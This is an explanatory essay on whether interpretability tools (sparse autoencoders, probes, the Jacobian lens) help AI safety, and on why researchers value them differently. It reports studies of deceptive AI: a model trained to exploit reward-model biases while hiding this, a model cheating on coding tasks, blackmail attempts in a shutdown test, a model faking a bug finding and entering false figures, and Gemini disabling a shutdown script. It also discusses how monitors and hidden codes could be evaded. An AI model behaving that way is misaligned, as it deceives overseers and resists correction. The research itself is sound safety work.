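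Latents did help the team clean its data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best latents for separating the two groups seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers then noticed that only the harmless examples contained questions. They removed differences like this before the final comparison, which presumably helped the ordinary probe too.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* compares the two approaches on a much wider range of datasets. Latents sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods didn't consistently improve the results. Simpler methods could also find accidental patterns in the data. According to Smith and colleagues, latents had an advantage mainly when many training labels were wrong, and perhaps when there were few examples. A follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, warns that an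 autoencoder's reconstruction error may be a poor guide to its usefulness on such tasks.

Anthropic researchers found that latents had a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology. They used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, which helps when the relevant clues are scattered. But an ordinary probe can also learn which tokens to attend to, and latents didn't systematically beat probes of this kind in the wider comparison.

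Goodfire objects that most of these comparisons may underestimate autoencoders because they used clean labels and test data similar to the training data. The objection doesn't fit the DeepMind study well, because the latents did worst on the unfamiliar prompts. It is more persuasive for noisy labels, where latents have sometimes performed best.

### Wrong labels and weak steering

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a larger comparison that covers both detection and steering. Its concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, come from the descriptions of 500 latents for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. A language model wrote training examples for each concept. The detection task was to recognise the concept in new text, and the steering task was to make the model include the concept in its answers to unrelated instructions.

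Another language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean, which is low if any one rating is low. An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 0 scores 0, even though its ordinary average is 1.33. These are the average results:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
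| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | not tested | 0.615 |
| One direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Latent chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

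Most of the problem with detection came from the labels. Choosing a different latent from the same dictionary raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917, which closed about 90% of the gap to the best method. Wu and colleagues note that the automatic labels tended to describe individual words and miss more abstract ideas. But a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so most of the concepts could be detected from vocabulary alone. These results may not apply to a concept like deception, which has no special vocabulary.

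Better selection didn't improve steering. The linear probe also steered badly, despite being one of the best detectors. This fits the earlier distinction between a probe vector, which reads a feature, and a representation vector, which changes it. Still, the steering results aren't strong evidence against linearity, because a single direction trained for both detection and steering scored 0.543, more than three times the latents' score, though well below prompting.

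Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the comparison was unfair to autoencoders. They labelled latents using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where people tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They looked for latents that were active in many posts with a given tag and few without it, filtered them further, and kept the 50 best matches for each forum. On Gemma 2 9B, latents from several forums steered about as well as LoRA had in the original study (about 0.6), but still worse than prompting.

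The result is hard to interpret because the two studies used different concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the Stack Exchange topics than on the original concepts, perhaps because the topics were simpler. LoRA might have scored higher on them too, but Jørgensen and Hansen reused its score from the original study. They also present choosing the steering strength separately for each latent as a change from the original method, but Wu and colleagues report choosing it separately for each concept.

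Part of the improvement probably came from better latents rather than better labels. The latents that Jørgensen and Hansen selected steered better than random ones even with their original labels, while 100 random latents did about as badly as in the first study. The dictionary therefore contains some directions that work well, and the weak linear representation hypothesis seems to hold for many ordinary topics. But finding directions this way requires labelled examples of the concept, whereas an autoencoder's main attraction for safety is that it might reveal something nobody thought to look for.

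*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* reports an attempt to reproduce Anthropic's steering demonstrations on Llama 3.1 8B, and it gives a practical example of a wrong label. The paper describes one latent that behaved as its label suggested. It was active in English, German and Japanese passages about coffee, and when the researchers strengthened it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

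Another latent, from a later layer, was also labeled as referring to coffee, but it was active on "coffin" too. When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model avoided the word "coffin" and wrote about a casket instead. The latent apparently tracked the letters "coff". Its effect on the model's output matched the text that activated it, so the autoencoder had found a pattern the model used, and only the label was wrong. A developer who relied on such a label to suppress a dangerous topic might remove one word and leave the topic untouched.

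Some failures are harder to explain. A latent labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences also activated for a camera's exposure setting. The label might be too narrow, or the latent might mix several concepts. Steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it often produced chaotic text, and in late layers it had little effect. The study shows that one successful demonstration is weak evidence that the next latent will work. It doesn't show how common these failures are, because the researchers worked mostly with individual examples.

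### Probes for deceptive statements

Deception is harder to label than a harmful request, because a false statement is deceptive only if the model has better information. In 2025, Apollo Research trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B, partly by using contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive. In tests on more realistic situations, such as a model concealing insider trading, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. Smith and colleagues mention that these probes also outperformed probes built on autoencoder latents.

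When Apollo set its probe to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. If only one response in 1,000 were deceptive, then among 100,000 responses the probe would catch 95 to 99 of the 100 deceptive ones and wrongly flag about 1,000 others, so only about 9% of the flagged responses would be deceptive. The probe could still be useful for choosing which responses to examine more closely, but Apollo judged its performance insufficient for a robust defence.

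Probes can also fail on changes that look trivial to a person. Levinstein and Herrmann found in 2023 that some probes for detecting true statements stopped working when the statements contained "not". For example, a probe might have learned to associate Paris with France, so it would label both "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France" as true.

More training data of the same kind wouldn't necessarily help. Smith and colleagues distinguish noise, which occurs only in particular training examples, from accidental patterns that predict the label throughout a dataset but not elsewhere. More data helps a probe ignore noise. But if every deceptive example follows an instruction to lie, a probe could learn to detect the instruction instead of the deception, and it would still score perfectly on any test built the same way.

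To find out what a deception probe has learned, researchers need examples in which deception and its usual clues come apart:

- The model writes a lying character for a story that the user requested.
- It repeats a falsehood that it has no reason to doubt.
- It deceives the user without any instruction to do so.

Only the last of these should activate the probe. If the probe responds to the story but misses the unprompted deception, it probably detects the topic of lying. The problem would then be the probe's label rather than nonlinearity, because the probe would have found a good direction for a different concept.

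### The audit of a model with a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues tested auditing more realistically, on a model they had given a secret objective. As *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* recounts, they trained the model to believe that reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, had certain biases, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. The model learned to exploit these biases and hide this from users.

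Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. Those three could examine the model's weights and search its training data, while the fourth could only prompt the model. The successful teams' methods included autoencoder latents, but the training data also contained descriptions of the biases, so the result doesn't show how much the latents added. It is better evidence for giving auditors more access than for any particular theory of features.

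The audit only had to show that the objective existed, so one recognisable clue was enough. The objective may also have been easier to find than one that arose by accident, because the researchers had trained the model on many documents about the biases. Merullo and colleagues found that models are more likely to represent a fact linearly when it appears often in the training data. If the same holds here, training on so many documents would have made a linear representation more likely.

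### Reading activations as lists of words

*Verbalizable Representations*, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026, takes another approach to naming directions. Its method, the Jacobian lens, produced the directions for individual words described earlier. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the activation vector would affect the model's final activation vectors, and averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts. The result is a matrix J. Leaving out a rescaling step, the score for word w is

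$$\text{score}(w) = u_w \cdot (J h)$$

where h is the activation vector and $u_w$ is the vector that the model normally uses to score w as its next word. The words with the highest scores form a short description of the activation.

The matrix J accounts for information changing position between layers. Suppose h is (0, 3) and the output vector for "secret" is (1, 0). Their dot product is 0, so "secret" seems absent. But if later layers move the second entry into the first position, Jh is (3, 0) and the dot product is 3. An older method called the logit lens applies the output vectors to h without multiplying by J first.

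The method needs the weak hypothesis, because it assumes that an activation's effect on later words is roughly linear. It doesn't need a complete dictionary or a single true list of features. It also produces its own labels, but only for concepts that fit into one token. For example, "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, appears as the separate words "prompt" and "injection".

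Typically, about 25 of these directions were active at once, and together they never accounted for more than 10% of the activations' variance. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists were mostly meaningless. Suppressing the directions reduced accuracy on two-step reasoning questions to nearly zero in the strongest version of the experiment, but hardly affected accuracy on multiple-choice questions or sentiment judgements.

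The lists can also leave out information that the model is using. In one example, the model correctly continued a passage with an adjective, but "adjective" appeared in the list only when the researchers asked which part of speech would come next. A safety-relevant property could be missing in the same way if the model uses it automatically and doesn't need to name it. *Verbalizable Representations* acknowledges that a well-practised form of misbehaviour might not appear. The habits of the misleading sales assistant may well be an example.

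Gurnee and colleagues tried the lens on the model with the hidden objective. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words even for prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the objective, and the logit lens showed neither for the model with it. The researchers already knew what to look for, however. An auditor who didn't would have to notice the two words among ordinary ones such as "chat" and "assistant", and wouldn't usually have a clean copy of the model for comparison.

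A second test used a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake" and "secretly" ranked highly as the model began its answer. They also ranked highly in an earlier version that had been trained on documents about cheating but not yet trained on real tasks through reinforcement learning. The words might therefore partly reflect those documents rather than what the model was about to do.

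### What developers have learned from these lists

The clearest evidence that these directions matter in a safety test comes from an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a fictional scenario, the model learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. It did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. After researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation", the model said it was being tested in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%).

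So the original test results probably depended partly on the model recognising the test. In most of the edited runs, it still refused, often because it considered blackmail wrong. Removing more than two dozen directions could have affected other parts of its reasoning, so 7% may not be its natural rate of misbehaviour. Still, behavioural tests alone would have missed this tendency.

Gurnee and colleagues also examined transcripts from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its 2026 release. In one, the model failed to find a bug in some software, then decided to insert one and claim to have found it. "Panic" appeared in the list when the model changed its plan, and "fake" appeared before the model mentioned anything deceptive in its text. In another transcript, "manipulation" appeared while the model was entering false performance figures.

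In these cases, people could also see the misconduct in the transcript, so the researchers knew where to look. A monitor would have to work without that help. The same word can also mean different things. "Fake" and "fraud" also appeared when Claude Opus 4.5 read invented search results, an incident discussed in its system card (the safety report published with a model), but there the model had recognised somebody else's deception. A monitor that reacted to "fake" would raise an alarm in both cases. *Verbalizable Representations* describes this as a general limitation, because a list shows which concepts are present but not how they are related.

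The researchers also tried to change what the model represents. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to give thoughtful answers when interrupted in the middle of a task and asked to reflect on its principles, but didn't train it to behave differently in the tasks themselves. Its average dishonesty score on a test about invented software bugs then fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 0 means openly admitting the invention. Removing the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25. The improvement on this test therefore depended largely on those directions.

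On a second test, in which the model had secret instructions to deceive users, training reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.05. Removing a smaller set of word directions raised the trained model's score to 0.23. But the same removal raised the original model's score by 0.10, so some of the effect wasn't specific to the new training.

Independent evidence is still limited. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the lens on an open model, which helps show that the basic method works elsewhere, but it doesn't test the safety results on Claude.

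### Models that describe activations in sentences

Some newer methods produce sentences instead of lists of words. *Verbalizable Representations* mentions three. In the simplest, researchers insert an activation vector into a prompt and ask the model itself to explain it. In another, they train a second model to answer questions about activation vectors. The third is a natural-language autoencoder, in which one model turns an activation vector into text and another tries to rebuild the vector from that text.

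None of these approaches needs a dictionary of named directions. A sentence can also express a relationship, such as "the user thinks the assistant is a doctor", which a list of words would leave unclear. Because the describing model is a large nonlinear network, it might decode information encoded on a circle or in another format that a linear probe would miss.

This flexibility creates the same problem as unrestricted maps in causal abstraction, because the describing model may do some of the computation itself. Suppose the original model has read a sum but hasn't yet calculated the answer. If the describing model can recover the two numbers, it could add them and report an answer the original model doesn't have yet. It could also recognise the topic and make up a plausible description. Gurnee and colleagues warn that such methods are more likely than the Jacobian lens to produce claims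 with no basis in the activations.

A simple check is to give another model only the text that the original model read and ask it the same questions. If it answers as well as the describing model, the descriptions may contain nothing that came from the activations. Researchers can also test the describing model on a model with a planted secret, as in the hidden-objective audit, and on a copy without the secret. A reliable describing model should report the secret only for the first.

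In a natural-language autoencoder, one model describes a vector in words and a second model rebuilds the vector from that description. Comparing the rebuilt vector with the original gives researchers another measure of accuracy. But the two models might have developed a private code in which, for example, "a calm blue sea" stands for deception. The rebuilt vector would then be accurate even though the description was misleading. One way to detect this is to have a third model paraphrase the description before the second model rebuilds the vector. A paraphrase keeps the ordinary meaning but would probably break the code, so a large drop in accuracy would be a warning sign.

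Researchers can also edit the description. If it says that the user is a doctor, they can change "doctor" to "patient", rebuild the vector and put it into the original model. The model should then explain a diagnosis in simpler terms. If its answer doesn't change, the description may have been wrong, or the model may have represented the user's job without using it. Repeating the edit at other layers, and on other questions where the user's job should matter, would help tell which explanation is right.

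## Do these beliefs explain why researchers value interpretability differently?

Researchers who have read the same experiments still disagree widely about how much interpretability can do for safety. A belief about features can explain this disagreement only if researchers differ over it and if changing their minds about it would change how useful they think interpretability is. We can roughly check both conditions from their published arguments.

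### Optimists with different pictures of a network

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known optimistic case in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He wants a "brain scan" for AI models that would be likely to detect lying, power-seeking and vulnerability to jailbreaks. He would bet strongly on this happening within five to ten years, and he says Anthropic aims for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

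Amodei writes about features as things researchers can count, which sounds like realism. Anthropic had found over 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, and he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. He argues that interpretability matters for safety because researchers need evidence that doesn't depend on the model's own answers. A deceptive model would also deceive people who test it, so he compares questioning it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. This argument doesn't depend on realism about features, and it would be just as strong if features were curved.

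Anthropic's interpretability researchers have been more cautious about cataloguing features. Olah called the idea highly speculative in 2023. A year later, he expected most interpretability work to carry over to features with several dimensions, so his hopes don't seem to depend on features being one-dimensional either.

Goodfire rejects straight lines as the universal building blocks of neural networks but is still optimistic about interpretability. In *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025), Goodfire's Eric Ho argues that these networks should be easier to understand than living things, because researchers can read every weight and activation and repeat any experiment. He also thinks the field has barely started, since he guesses that fewer than 150 people worldwide work on it full time. The number helix is evidence against the claim that every feature has one dimension, but Ho counts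 it as a reason for optimism because it suggests that models converge on concise structures.

Bushnaq and Sharkey doubt that a single dictionary can describe a model's activations, so they decomposed its weights instead. They also co-wrote a long list of unsolved questions with researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025). They have spent years looking for better units, which suggests they don't think that starting with the wrong ones makes interpretability hopeless.

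Beren Millidge, another AI researcher, argued that a great deal does depend on linearity. If networks are almost linear inside, simple linear methods should give people a high degree of understanding and control, and the remaining task is to find the right directions to adjust. Superposition would still hinder a full account of a network's circuits, but it would matter much less for control, because an optimiser searching for a useful direction can deal with the overlaps by itself. Millidge therefore called near-linearity the best case for both interpretability and control.

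A commenter supported this with a theorem about concepts that correspond to linear conditions on the variables underlying some data. Under mild assumptions, researchers can recover n such concepts from n + 2 suitable datasets, however many variables there are. Recovering five concepts would take seven datasets, whereas recovering 1,000 underlying variables would take about 1,000 datasets. This helps someone who wants to control a few known properties, though it doesn't help with dangers nobody has thought of.

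Prompting beat steering in the comparison by Wu and colleagues, which seems to weaken the argument that linear features help researchers control models. Linearity may make steering easier, but that doesn't make steering the best option.

### Sceptics who accept that many features are linear

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind helped produce some of the best evidence that features are directions, including the Othello experiments and the work on refusal. Yet he responded to Amodei's essay by arguing that interpretability won't provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), though he once believed it could. He now thinks the optimistic argument judges behavioural tests more strictly than interpretability. Interpretability tools also miss things, and researchers have no correct answers to check them against. A model may also have many rare, messy special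 cases alongside its clean structure.

Nanda guessed that deception belongs to the clean part. Someone can therefore be fairly hopeful about the feature that matters most for safety and still doubt that anyone can guarantee its absence. To show that a model contains no deception, researchers would have to know how much of the model they need to understand, and Nanda couldn't say whether that was 90% or 99.99%.

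In December 2025, his team adopted a strategy based on a similar view. Nanda (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to solving problems that would help the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence) go well. The team now tries the simplest methods first and measures progress with "proxy tasks", such as extracting a hidden goal from a model trained to have one.

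The post's main example comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misbehaviour in Anthropic's existing alignment tests had dropped to 0% because the model was good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. They derived this direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The post says the direction might also have contained some misalignment, but thinks this is unlikely.

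*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also lists the beliefs that the new strategy depends on. The main ones are that the team's priority is for AGI to go well and that it wants results within about ten years. The team's picture of what networks are like inside resembles Nanda's clean structure with a messy tail, but the team says in a footnote that this picture is "not a crux for our pivot".

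That is the most direct testimony available, though people can be wrong about their own reasons. The same post mentions superposition and the persistent error of sparse autoencoders among the obstacles to complete reverse-engineering. The team had taken up autoencoders hoping to find an interpretable description of any activation, and would presumably have been slower to change course if the error had disappeared. Whether a tool could recover the features and be useful seems to have mattered more than whether the features were linear.

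The change was also less drastic than some accounts suggest. In its post, the team describes ambitious reverse-engineering as one bet among several and doesn't ask anyone to stop working on it. Robert Wiblin went further when he introduced an interview with Nanda, describing the field's most ambitious vision as "probably dead".

Smith, who works on the same team, has become more certain that the strong hypothesis is false. He later wrote that the title of his 2024 essay should have said the hypothesis "is wrong", and that he had hedged to avoid announcing that sparse autoencoders were doomed. He now thinks his regress argument was probably always fatal to any version that includes monosemanticity. But he still thinks that networks represent many things as directions and that sparse autoencoders are useful for exploration.

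In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that researchers should spend less on mechanistic work. They suspect that models may not rely on neat human concepts at all, but their main objection is about size. A large model's weights fill terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could compress its behaviour into a paragraph without losing the unusual cases, where many of the risks are. They also point to the field's poor record. In a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components involved in one task, and those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

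Yet Hendrycks and Hiscott expect safety gains from representation engineering, which identifies patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them. They report using it to make models more honest and harder to attack. A commenter on the article pointed out that this approach also assumes that concepts are linear.

Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher who helped create the benchmark used by Wu and colleagues, belongs to the school of causal abstraction, whose main method searches for features as directions, just as sparse autoencoders do. He objects that autoencoders always lose information, that their latents aren't unique, and that they are expensive. He estimates that training one well-known public collection of them would cost over $200,000 in computing, and thinks that thousands of small supervised models would often be cheaper. He also has doubts about his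 own school's methods, which can find structure in random networks.

### Who would change their estimate?

The table shows how each estimate would probably move, based on these arguments. The middle column is for the case where researchers prove that every feature is a direction, and the last column is for the case where they discover that the concepts that matter for safety are rarely stored as directions.

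| Researcher | If the strong form were proved | If directions were rare for safety concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Perhaps an earlier brain scan | A later one, because current tools look for directions |
| Goodfire | Little change | A search for other structures |
| Millidge | More hope of control | Much less |
| Nanda | Little change unless a tool could also find all the features | Less, because probes and steering would lose value |
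| Smith | More interest in listing features, if they were also interpretable | Less use for autoencoders in exploration |
| Hendrycks and Hiscott | Little change, because the list would be too long | Less hope for representation engineering |
| Potts | Little change, because dictionaries still wouldn't be unique | A need for new causal methods |

The strong form is a crux for Millidge and, on the question of listing features, for Smith. It would do little to change Hendrycks and Hiscott's view. Reading the labels of a billion features at one per second would take a person almost 32 years without sleep. AI systems could read them faster, but people would then have to trust those systems.

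Most of the changes in the estimates are in the last column, because nearly everyone relies on the weak hypothesis that some useful concepts are directions. Nobody in the table denies that hypothesis, so it doesn't explain why their estimates differ. They do disagree about the strong hypothesis, but few of their estimates depend on it.

These are a few outspoken people, and most of them have a stake in the answer. Amodei's company has made interpretability central to its plans, Goodfire's business is interpretability, and Hendrycks helped develop the alternative he recommends. A survey of ordinary researchers might find more people whose view of interpretability's value depends on whether features are linear.

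Actual changes of mind are better evidence than imagined ones. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a co-founder of the French Center for AI Safety, criticized the case for interpretability at length and later reviewed his own predictions. He had become more hopeful, mainly because sparse autoencoders had worked better than he expected and simple probes had detected models with hidden triggers. He also wrote in the review that the strong feature hypothesis was probably false. So he came to think more was feasible without accepting the theory that was supposed to justify the tools.

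An argument about representations did change one researcher's view. After reading Smith's essay, a co-author of the 2024 study on unreliable steering vectors wrote that agents' goals now seemed more likely to be tacit, which would make interpreting agents much harder. This question of whether a goal has a variable at all can matter more than whether the variable lies along a line, because a better probe could find a curved variable but no probe can find one that doesn't exist.

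The field as a whole doesn't seem to have followed the theory closely either. Potts complained in August 2024 that researchers were converging on autoencoders without a record of success. He recalls that results critical of them had little effect until influential insiders began to voice doubts, and then enthusiasm collapsed. In his view, enthusiasm rose and fell more suddenly than the evidence justified. Smith doubts that his essay had much to do with the change.

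### Standards, alternatives and deadlines

Much of the disagreement is about what would count as success. *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a dispute between Nanda and Leo Gao, who defends a long-term search for circuits that are necessary and sufficient for a model's behaviour. Gao hopes such deep understanding will still apply when models change. The post attributes the dispute to the lack of an agreed end goal. Greater faith in dictionaries is unlikely to explain Gao's position, since his own team reported the apparent floor on autoencoder error.

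Nanda suggests, tentatively, that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Someone who holds to that standard will call a safeguard that catches 80% of dangerous plans a failure, while someone who wants to reduce risk will find it useful. If such safeguards failed independently, it would take five to meet the standard, since four would still miss 0.16% of plans. Real safeguards often fail together, which is why Nanda values interpretability as one layer among several, provided its mistakes differ from those of the other layers. He and Amodei are closer on this question than their conclusions suggest, because Amodei also asks for a scan with a high probability of finding problems, not a proof.

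People who agree about how well a method works may still disagree about whether to use it, because they compare it with different alternatives. The DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused because it couldn't both finish its maths problems and allow the shutdown. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied. They had found a good explanation without using features, so even an interpretability tool that worked perfectly could have added almost nothing.

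Segerie thinks public explanation of AI risks, safety standards and tests for dangerous capabilities have probably reduced risk more than interpretability has, and that too many junior researchers choose interpretability. Even a complete solution would leave dangers that don't involve deceptive models. Ho thinks the field has too few people. The two are partly answering different questions, since a field can be valuable as a whole and still be a poor choice for the next person who joins it.

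People who otherwise agree also value interpretability differently because of deadlines. Amodei's five to ten years for the scan would end between 2030 and 2035, but he thought extremely powerful AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027. By his own estimates, the scan would probably come too late, so he wants more researchers and export controls that might gain a year or two. Nanda's team thinks AGI is likely enough to arrive within two to five years that it favours work that would produce results in that time. Potts thinks that fully reverse-engineering large models might take 40 years, or even 400, and that DeepMind gave it only about four. But he accepts that smaller projects make more sense if the aim is safety.

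The deadline affects the choice of project only if people can predict which research will be useful. A commenter under the DeepMind post doubted that they can, asking how Newton or Darwin could have predicted the uses of their theories before developing them. The DeepMind team agrees that undirected curiosity sometimes leads to breakthroughs, but thinks interpretability researchers already follow their curiosity too often. Both views are compatible with every feature being linear.

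How much researchers value interpretability also depends on how much they trust other evidence about a model, such as its written reasoning. Nanda considered reading that reasoning an easier opportunity than interpretability, partly because a model probably has to write down intermediate steps when a task is near the limit of its ability. This advantage may not last, because future models might reason in vectors instead of words. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls detecting deception in such reasoning extremely important but hard to study before researchers know what those models will look like.

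Suppose reading a model's reasoning catches 90% of its dangerous plans, and a probe catches half of the rest. The probe then adds 5 percentage points. If the reasoning becomes harder to follow and reading it catches only 50%, the same probe adds 25 points, provided it still catches half of what the reader misses. The probe would be five times as useful, even though nobody had learned anything new about features.
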